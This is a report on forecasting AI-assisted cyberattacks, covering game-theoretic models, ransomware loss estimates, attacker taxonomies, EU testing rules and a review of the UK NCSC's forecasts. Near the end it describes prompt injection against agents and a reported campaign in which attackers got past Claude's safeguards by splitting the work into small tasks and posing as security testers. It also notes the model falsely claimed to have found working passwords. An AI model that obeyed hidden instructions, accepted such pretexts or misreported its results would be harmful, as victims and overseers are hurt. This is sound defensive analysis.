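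Colbaugh and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this drift in advance. Their algorithm looks for the change in the 20 numbers that would cause the most mistakes, with a penalty for large changes because spammers still need their messages to sell something. It then fits the filter to the changed messages instead of the original ones. They trained the filter once, on the 1,000 oldest spam and 1,000 oldest legitimate messages, and ran it on the next four years of mail. Its accuracy barely fell, while a standard naive Bayes filter trained on the same messages got much worse.

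The result is impressive, but spammers in those years were adapting to other people's filters, not this one. The filter might not have kept working for four years if a large email provider had adopted it.

Colbaugh and colleagues also tried to predict an attacker's next move. They studied 20 events: seven politically motivated attacks that flooded websites or networks with traffic, six natural disturbances such as earthquakes, and seven periods when people discussed such attacks online but none succeeded. Using blog posts published up to a week before each attack, their algorithm classified all 20 events correctly. With posts from up to two weeks before, it still classified 95% correctly. The best warning sign was discussion that had spread across many separate communities of blogs.

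Twenty events is a small sample. The method also needs attackers who talk in public, as political activists do when they want others to join in. A gang planning to steal card numbers would give no such warning.

### How attackers' AI lowers the value of defence

Spam filters and spammers left years of data. For AI-assisted hacking there is much less, so researchers have turned to theory. Bono models a race in which an attacker and a defender each decide how much to invest in AI. The chance of a breach follows a formula that is easiest to read as odds:

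odds of a breach = odds without AI × attack strength ÷ (1 + defence strength)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. Without AI on either side, the odds of a breach are 1 to 4, a 20% chance.
2. The defender buys AI with a strength of 3. The odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%.
3. The attacker buys AI that doubles the strength of an attack. The odds rise to 1 to 8, or 11%.
4. The attacker's AI also finds ways around the defender's tools, which cuts defence strength from 3 to 1.5. The odds rise to 1 to 5, or 17%.

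The "adversarial discount" is the share of the defence's effectiveness lost in step 4, here 50%. A defender who has bought more AI loses more in this step, and one who has bought none loses nothing, so buying defences can give the attacker a stronger reason to invest. Buying them still helps the defender. If the defender triples the original strength to 9 and the attacker again halves it, the chance of a breach is about 8%.

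Both sides then keep adjusting their spending. They are at an *equilibrium* when neither would gain by changing its spending alone. Bono's main result is that there is only one equilibrium where both sides invest, provided that attackers get diminishing returns from extra AI and their AI doesn't wear down defences too quickly. If there is also no equilibrium where one side spends nothing, the race ends at the same point wherever it starts. A defender who invests late will get there too, but will suffer more breaches on the way.

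The outcome depends on how quickly attackers' AI erodes defences. If the erosion is slow, attackers find AI unprofitable and stop buying it, but if it is fast, both sides end up spending heavily.

However, Bono's proof has a gap. In the game as described, each side takes the other's spending as given, but in the proof the attacker anticipates how the defender will respond, which can change the outcome. Bono's simulations settled down over a wide range of values, so the conclusion may often hold anyway.

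The most important factor in the model is whether a warning from one system helps to protect others. A company may have to defend its email, laptops, online storage and much else with one team of analysts. Suppose that when the team has a single system to defend, the first unit of attacking AI raises the risk a quarter as much as the first unit of defensive AI lowers it. This ratio is 0.25, and any ratio below 1 favours the defender. If the analysts divide their attention equally among N systems, and a share γ of what they learn from one is useful on each of the others, the ratio becomes 0.25 × N ÷ (1 + γ(N − 1)).

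| Share of each warning that is useful elsewhere (γ) | 1 system | 10 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With 100 systems, sharing even a tenth of each warning removes about nine tenths of the attacker's advantage. The effect is smaller if automated tools can watch extra systems without reducing the attention the team gives each one. Sharing also does little against an attack through a trusted supplier, because the supplier's customers are compromised automatically and warnings can only help them catch what the attacker does next.

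When a company links its warnings, attackers may also switch to simpler, weaker attacks, because a complicated attack leaves traces in each system it moves through, and the company can connect them. A spy agency with a valuable target would probably switch rather than give up.

Bono argues that companies will share too few warnings, because most of the benefit goes to others, and will spend too much on private defences that only divert attackers to other companies. This argument is plausible but informal, because the model contains only one defender.

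### A race with two possible endings

In another theoretical model, who wins depends on the starting point. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies attacks on banks and other institutions that rely on AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and their numbers are illustrative.

Defenders can try to detect attacks, or they can remove what attackers could exploit. A bank, for example, might monitor an AI agent for suspicious payments or take away its power to make large ones. The bank would have to improve its monitoring whenever attackers improved, but the burden of taking away that power would stay the same however skilled they became.

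In one example, future costs count for 10% less with each period. Monitoring costs a total of 5 units if attackers never improve, 10 if their capability grows by 5% per period, and 50 if it grows by 9%. If it grows by 10% or more, no budget is large enough to cover monitoring. Removing the dangerous power has a one-time cost of 2 units.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this comparison doesn't model the defender's own capability as growing separately. If AI also makes monitoring 9% cheaper each period, the total goes back to 5 units. The steep rise in cost therefore depends on attackers' tools improving faster than the price of monitoring falls. The argument for removing dangerous powers is safer, although a bank whose agents can't make payments loses the value of those payments.

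Some weaknesses can only be removed gradually. The defender builds up protection against them at a steady rate while attackers open new ones, and stronger attackers open them faster. Protection also makes it harder for attackers to build up their capability. In the monograph's example, attackers with capability above 0.6 open weaknesses faster than the defender can close them, and attackers' capability grows whenever protection is below 1.61. If capability starts at 0.3 and protection at 2, attackers' capability dwindles. If both start at 1, protection runs out and attackers' capability grows without limit.

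Bono's race, by contrast, can reach the same outcome from any starting point. The models differ mainly because Bono's attacker and defender both change their spending when it is no longer worthwhile, whereas the defender in this model adds protection at a fixed rate. A bank that saw its protection running out would presumably spend more. The runaway ending is therefore more realistic where defenders can't respond, perhaps because they lack money or staff, or don't notice in time.

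When Nagaraj and Lee let attackers choose how much to invest, protection reduces both the harm attackers can do with a given capability and how much they invest in building it. If protection halves that harm, attackers also invest half as much, so the total harm falls to a quarter. The exact figure depends on Nagaraj and Lee's cost formula, but a less rewarding target also attracted fewer attacks in the break-even examples.

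Their work also shows the danger of defences that fail together. AI monitors that use the same underlying model will tend to miss the same attacks. If 30% of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, adding monitors cannot reduce the variance of their combined error below 30% of a single monitor's. Companies therefore benefit from sharing warnings, but they are less well protected when their monitors all miss the same attacks.

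Years of small thefts may be poor evidence about the chance of a very large attack. Nagaraj and Lee argue that criminals avoid targets such as a major payment system because an attack would bring severe retaliation. An attacker who wants to cause maximum damage does not fear retaliation, but may do nothing visible until the main attack.

### When both sides search harder

AI could also act like extra staff for both attackers and defenders. The *offence–defence balance* is which side a change in technology helps more once both have adopted it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws, growing investment helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

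A simplified calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders don't. If each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, attackers can use 0.1 × 0.9 × 100, or nine flaws, on average. At 50% they can use 25. At 90% the number falls back to nine, because the defenders have found most of the same flaws, and at 99% it falls to about one.

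This assumes that everyone installs a fix as soon as it comes out. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the fix changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The table adds the flaws that attackers can use this way against an organisation that is missing some fixes.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Usable flaws, all fixes installed | Usable flaws, 20% of fixes missing | Usable flaws, 50% of fixes missing |
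|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

Better searching for flaws eventually benefits an organisation that installs every fix. But it leaves an organisation that misses half its fixes much worse off than poor searching did, because each missed fix reveals a flaw that attackers might not have found themselves.

Defenders would do better than the table shows if both sides used the same AI model, because they would tend to find the same flaws, and worse if attackers searched first. An attacker may need only one flaw. Even in the table's best case, which leaves about one usable flaw on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one remains.

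Two sides with equal tools wouldn't necessarily be equal overall. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that the advantage would shift to areas where people can still add to what AI can do, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment, or help from an insider.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

By autumn 2026, AI was helping to find software flaws very quickly. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said at the launch of its annual report that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. A British government trial of AI on its own live networks, planned to last four weeks,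 found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

These figures don't show which side is ahead. A thousand fixes in a month could mean that defenders are using up the supply of flaws, or that there are far more flaws than anyone thought. If the number of fixes later falls while people search just as hard, the supply is probably running low, although programmers add new flaws whenever they write code.

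The figures also don't show how many organisations installed the fixes. Martin reports that the agency thinks even government-linked hackers often get in because the victim was too slow to install an available fix.

The delay matters more as attackers get faster. Suppose attackers need ten days after a fix comes out to build an attack, and a company takes 30 days to install it. The company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29. Cutting it further to an hour adds less than a day of exposure. But if attackers need one day and the company installs the fix in five, its exposure falls from 29 days to four. Once attackers are that fast, a forecast of the damage depends mainly on how quickly organisations install fixes.

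At the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Within weeks, the NCSC described incidents in which AI agents searched organisations' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in quick succession. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

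Yet *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's assessment that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at low cost, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to others. AI had lowered the cost of an attempt in the break-even condition, which made familiar weaknesses worth trying on many more targets. A forecaster who watched only for new kinds of attack would have missed this change.

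### Do defenders have the advantage?

Despite these attacks, the NCSC's annual report concludes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" as AI changes cybersecurity. Defenders own or operate the systems under attack, so they can install monitoring tools, change how the systems work and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

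This argument is reasonable because defenders can search their own code before releasing it, which gives them a head start on any flaw that AI can find. They can remove a risky feature, as in Nagaraj and Lee's example of permanent prevention. They can also connect warnings from systems that an attacker sees only one at a time.

The best case against it comes from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's own chief technology officer for architecture. In September, he argued in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attackers get a clear sign of success, because an attack either works or it doesn't. AI agents do well on tasks with such a sign. Defensive work often has none, since a quiet week could mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

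Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, and the agent can try again. A bad fix can cut off a company's remote access, and a badly chosen network rule can stop part of the business from working. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. Chismon suggests that some company directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down their computers and a defensive mistake that does the same.

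Chismon's objection applies to some kinds of defence more than others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces its joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses of AI: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Defenders who search for flaws in advance get nearly as clear a sign of success as attackers do, and they can work on a copy of the system, where mistakes are harmless. They need to be careful when changing a live system, which may help explain why software makers issue fixes at record rates while their customers are slow to install them.

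Defenders could narrow the gap by making changes easier to test and undo. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action partly by how predictable and reversible it is, and starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising reports for human analysts. Chismon accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on. The British government is nevertheless putting £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents.

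The two views are compatible if the annual report describes what defenders could achieve and Chismon describes what they can do now. But defenders differ widely. Owning a system is less of an advantage if its maker no longer issues fixes, and Horne criticised organisations for running such systems to save money. Attackers can also choose their targets, as card fraudsters did when they moved to small travel agencies that couldn't afford fraud detection. Even if AI helps the average defender more than the average attacker, total losses could rise because attackers concentrate on the organisations that are slowest to change. A forecast should therefore treat organisations that install fixes within days separately from those that take months.

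## From AI capability to attack: threat models for misuse

Forecasts of AI differ widely in how they treat attackers. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a well-known timeline of AI capability. It measured tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending this trend gives a forecast of what models will be able to do, but that forecast doesn't account for attackers.

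"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes attackers who adapt. Chinese spies steal an American company's best model, and the company tightens its security. The US government retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has already hardened its data centres. Later, the AI systems work against their developer. But the human attackers are mostly governments, and the kind of criminals who sent spam and stole card numbers hardly appear.

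The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, covers the use of AI by both criminals and state-linked hackers. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI and does not forecast how many attacks will result.

AI developers' safety frameworks, such as Google's, tie precautions to capability thresholds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve of these frameworks. Meta's descriptions are among the more detailed. They cover possible makers of chemical or biological weapons, from small cells with little skill to "a group with extensive resources", and Meta wants its tests to "model competent, incentivized adversaries". But a capability threshold doesn't predict how attackers would respond when a developer adds a new safeguard against harmful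 use.

| Forecast | Attackers | Do they adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's timeline | None | No |
| "AI 2027" | Mainly governments, and AI systems themselves | Yes, over several rounds |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Criminals and state-linked hackers | Discussed, but not forecast |
| Meta's framework | Groups with different skills and resources | Only as far as testers imitate them |

The other frameworks vary widely in how they describe attackers. The start-up Magic imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Some developers write of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attackers. Anthropic describes people who might build weapons of mass destruction but does not describe hackers.

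Zhang notes that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models have mostly published nothing of the kind. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, then run and alter the model. Its developer can't withdraw it later, so these companies have the most reason to think about attackers in advance.

### Why a test score is not a harm forecast

During 2025, the best AI models went from solving about 20% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to solving more than half. Cybercrime didn't necessarily increase by the same proportion.

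A hypothetical gang attempts 1,000 attacks a year, of which 60 succeed. A new model could raise that to 120. But if a free open-weight model already gets the gang to 100, the new one adds only 20. If the developer's safeguards also keep the gang from using the new model for half of its attempts, it adds only 10, for a total of 110. And if the gang has only enough staff to extort money from 80 victims a year, the new model makes no difference.

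Potential victims will respond too. If they use AI to fix their own weaknesses and this halves the gang's success rate, the gang will succeed 55 times a year, fewer than before it had AI.

The key measure for the first of these steps is *uplift*, or how much an AI system improves an attacker's results over what that attacker could do without it. Uplift depends on what else is available to the attacker. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. If so, good safeguards on a closed model may only delay attackers until they can download an equally capable open-weight model.

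Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only a search engine. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices without access. That is a large gain in knowledge, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. AI often provided little uplift for election deepfakes because people could have made similar fakes cheaply without it.

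A low test score doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the testers may not have found everything it can do. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Turning test scores into expected losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on the steps between a test score and the harm. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. At one end is an amateur with up to $1,000 who redirects a company's invoice payments, and at the other a government's best hackers stealing missile designs. In every model:

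expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their fullest example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The attackers steal a company's data, lock its computers and demand payment. Murray and colleagues assume that, without AI, ten gangs would each make 200 attempts a year. If 6.4% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, the expected loss is $102 million a year.

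Murray and colleagues calculated the 6.4% by dividing the attack into steps. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour with 14 categories, such as getting into a network or sending data out of it. They kept the steps where a failure would stop the attack and estimated the chance of success at each, assuming the previous step had worked. The attacker has to get through every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of these estimates.

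Estimating each step separately shows where the bottlenecks are. Murray and colleagues put the chance of success at 65% for spreading to other computers, 90% for collecting the data, 90% for staying in contact with the hijacked machines and 80% for locking the files. The chance that all four succeed is 42%. AI that made all the other steps certain could raise the overall success rate from 6.4% to 42% at most. AI that perfected only the spreading would raise it to just under 10%.

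Data on past attacks are poor because criminals and victims publish little, so Murray and colleagues checked whether the gang's income was plausible. Only about 30% of victims pay, so the gang receives an average of $165,000 per successful attack. A gang of ten would take in $2.1 million a year, or roughly $150,000 per person after costs. They assumed a Russian cybersecurity professional earns about $30,000, so the crime would easily pass the break-even condition there. Because recovery is expensive, each successful attack costs the victim about five times what the gang receives. A forecaster therefore needs the victim's losses to estimate the harm, and the gang's income to estimate how many people will find the crime worthwhile.

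### How experts estimated the effect of AI

Murray and colleagues then connected the model to AI scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which is built from real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. They ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty. Then they asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how many gangs there would be, and how often each step would succeed, if an AI system could solve a given task and every easier one.

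Nine of the 43 experts invited agreed to take part. Each participant gave 50 sets of answers, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The group then discussed the answers, and everyone estimated again.

A computer combined the experts' answers by drawing values at random many times, as in adversarial risk analysis. Each draw used one expert's ranges, and together the draws gave a distribution of possible losses.

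The process took so long that the human experts covered only the ransomware attack on smaller companies. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so the researchers had to convert the scores. In the best BountyBench result they knew of, a system found five flaws, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder tasks. This conversion may understate the danger, since an attacker might need to solve only one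 of the hard tasks.

Some of the links between tests and quantities are also weak. Neither test measures how well an AI model deceives people, which the invoice fraud depends on. The ransomware model ties ransom size to Cybench scores because some Cybench tasks involve encryption, though Murray and colleagues concede that the scores may have little to do with ransom size.

### What the models found

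AI with the capabilities of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. The increase was greatest for the amateur's invoice fraud, because AI was already good at researching targets and writing personalised emails. Expected losses were higher still if AI could solve every task in both tests. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase.

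For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' answers gave these annual losses:

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve every test task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The most likely loss isn't comparable to the $102 million without AI, though the two are almost the same. The $102 million is the product of best guesses, while the most likely loss is the peak of a skewed distribution whose average is much higher. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so the second row is probably the better guide now.

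The expected loss fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which excluded some of the highest losses and lowered the average. That part of the fall comes from the method, so it isn't evidence about how useful AI is to spies.

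Where both groups answered the same questions, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' answers implied much larger increases in total loss, sometimes more than ten times as large. Human judgement wasn't always reliable either, as one expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

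Murray and colleagues suggest comparing scenarios rather than using the exact numbers for decisions. Even comparing scenarios seems risky, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges may have turned an increase into a decrease. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two forecasters who expect very different losses can check whether they disagree about the number of gangs, the chance of success or the damage.

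### Fixed defenders and missing attacks

These models let attackers respond to better AI, but not to better defences. For example, the simulated experts' most likely number of gangs rises from 10 without AI to 12 with October 2025's AI and 18 with AI that can solve every task. Defenders don't change. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster, but say the models could include them. The number of gangs is also an expert's guess, whereas a game model would derive it from what the crime earns.

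The models assume that attackers can use everything an AI system can do, either by getting around its safeguards or by altering an open-weight model. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the models' estimates by the chance that an attacker gets such access once safeguards improve. But a fixed percentage would make the forecast static again. If 30% of gangs can get access, they can sell it to the rest, and Britain's NCSC has already reported attackers using illegally resold access.

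New kinds of attack are a bigger problem for this method, which starts with how often an attack happens now and estimates how AI would change that. If nobody currently attempts the attack, the starting number is zero, and no multiplier will raise it. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. An analyst can imagine that attack and guess how many people would try it. If nobody has thought of an attack, the analyst has no scenario to start from, and Murray and colleagues say forecasting it would need a different approach.

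Very large losses are also hard to capture because the experts estimated averages. People are bad at allowing for rare disasters when they estimate an average, even though such a disaster can make up much of the expected loss.

### Describing attackers before releasing a model

MITRE ATT&CK describes what attackers have done in real incidents. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, another standard framework, divides an attack into seven stages so that defenders can interrupt it. Both help analysts investigate an attack or find gaps in a company's defences. They are less helpful to a developer who wants to know who might misuse a model that isn't out yet.

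Zhang's taxonomy, published online in August 2026, describes potential attackers by six attributes. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and the table shows the lowest and highest.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Uses ordinary chatbots | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Complete mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
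| Infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

Zhang based the money tiers partly on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe cost less than $50,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money making the nerve gas sarin.

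The RAND Corporation sorts hacking operations into five levels, which Murray and colleagues used. The middle level combines about ten experienced professionals, several months, a budget of up to $1 million and existing infrastructure. Zhang separates these attributes because they don't always rise together. In one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised microbiology graduate works alone with less than $1,000, but has months to spare and can use a university laboratory. In another, a criminal group of five has more money, but wants results within a week and knows little about its targets.

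These attackers call for different tests. The graduate already knows the biology, so a developer should test whether the model helps an expert with planning. For the criminals, the developer should test whether the model speeds up research on a target. Rating both attackers "moderately capable" in a framework would hide this difference.

Zhang wants developers to record these profiles before testing, as medical researchers do with their trial plans, which would stop a company from picking a convenient attacker after seeing the results. The tiers may need more work first. The graduate is in the second tier for AI skill, which means running one's own copy of a model, but is described as having barely used anything beyond consumer chatbots. If the examples don't match the tiers, two analysts could easily describe the same attacker differently.

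The taxonomy also has no attribute for what attackers want. A profile can show that a group could carry out an attack, but not whether the group would gain from it or what the group would do if a safeguard stopped it. And a profile describes an attacker at one moment, but people may use an open-weight model for years, gaining better tools and more money over that time. Developers of open-weight models should therefore test them against stronger attackers than those they expect at release.

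### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires *elicitation*, which the Code defines as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities". The aim is for a test to measure everything someone could probably get from the model, so testers might give it more computing time, extra tools or further training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least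 state-of-the-art methods, and these must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success is about 10% in five tries and 87% in 100. A developer that tests the model with only five tries will therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker who can make 100 could do. Zhang also cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did better on hacking tasks when they had a larger computing budget.

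The state-of-the-art requirement should stop a developer from justifying a weak test by assuming a weak attacker. But somebody still has to decide who the potential misusers are, because the Code's glossary doesn't define them precisely. It is more precise about outsiders who might attack the developer itself, for example to steal a model. It defines those who don't work for a government as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure.

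If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code also requires the developer to report it within five days of finding out. The reports should cover any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If developers report fully, regulators could see how attackers adapt after a model's release, which no test before release can show.

### AI agents as targets

An AI agent that reads web pages or email for its user can become a target. Someone can hide instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as though they came from the user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker in this case is whoever supplies the material. In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant let an email make it leak private data without the recipient doing anything. A threat model that covers only malicious users will miss such attacks, and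 checking users' identities won't stop them. Safeguards tested only against fixed attacks also tend to look stronger than they are. Chhabra and colleagues cite research in which attacks tailored to eight defences against hidden instructions succeeded about half the time.

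## How AI threat forecasts that named attackers have fared

Most threat models for AI describe what attackers might do without giving a date or a probability, so nobody can check them afterwards. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, has been more exact. Since January 2024 it has published assessments of AI-assisted hacking that name kinds of attacker and give rough dates. For likelihood it uses a fixed scale that British intelligence analysts share:

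| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Events that the agency calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten, so if one happens, that doesn't mean the forecast was bad. Even ten such forecasts would prove little, because if each event had an independent 30% chance, there would be a 92% chance of between one and five happening.

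The agency's first two assessments use "unlikely" only once each. They use "almost certain" or "almost certainly" more than 25 times, often for claims hardly anyone would dispute, such as that organisations using AI will need to keep its security up to date. Counting correct judgements would therefore overstate how well the agency forecasts, and the riskier judgements are a better test.

### January 2024: most help for the least skilled

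The first assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the two years from January 2024. It sorted attackers into three classes and rated how much AI would help each as "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" or "significant uplift".

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
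|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malware and other attack code | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving between computers inside a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Getting stolen data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

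The agency expected AI to help most with deception, because a criminal could now write a convincing email without the spelling mistakes that often gave phishing away. It expected that writing malware and moving through a network would still depend on human experts. The agency thought it highly likely that only attackers with expertise, money and good training data would use AI in more sophisticated ways. It judged more advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

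Judging by public evidence, that date was right. Nobody has published a convincing case of AI running an advanced attack in 2024, although a state that had managed it would probably have kept it secret.

The NCSC also said it assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period, giving the example of a system that learns to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. No such system appeared in those two years, so the assumption was correct. But it protected the forecast less than it seemed to, because AI can improve greatly without a breakthrough. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, so it grows about elevenfold in two years even though no single doubling would be considered a breakthrough.

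The agency's most confident judgement, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, is the hardest to score. The agency wrote that rises in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would "indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". That test is too easy to pass, because attacks can get worse for other reasons. In October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature of refrigeration units in French supermarkets, and food thawed. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says in ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) that the units ran on outdated technology with default passwords and a direct connection to the internet, and that AI was not involved.

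The agency's own incident counts don't help either. It rated 204 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 80 for the following year. Unless the agency changed how it classifies incidents, the worst attacks became rarer while AI got much better. AI may still have increased their number, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

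### May 2025: skilled people stay in the loop

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC changed its view of where AI would matter most. It now thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. Sixteen months earlier, it had expected such help to be limited and to go mainly to attackers who were already capable.

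The agency judged "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely up to 2027 and expected that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". But it said those people would almost certainly experiment with automating parts of an attack, such as finding flaws or quickly changing malware to avoid detection. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

Six months later, the AI developer Anthropic reported that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. To get around Claude's safeguards, the attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code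 to exploit them, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made about four to six important decisions in each campaign. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

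So the judgement about full automation still held, since skilled people were still involved. But they were doing much less than most readers of the May assessment would have expected.

The January 2024 forecast fared worse. The campaign took place in September 2025, within the forecast's two-year period. The agency had expected AI to help least with moving between computers inside a network, but Claude did that too. A capable state group could presumably have done it by hand, so one campaign can't show how large the uplift was, but "minimal" looks wrong. The attackers also didn't need their own training data. They used a commercial model and mostly ordinary hacking tools.

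The NCSC had, however, considered it a realistic possibility that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread. Some security researchers also doubted Anthropic's account because the company published few of the technical traces others would need to check it. Anthropic had an interest in the story, which showed that its model was powerful and its monitoring worked.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

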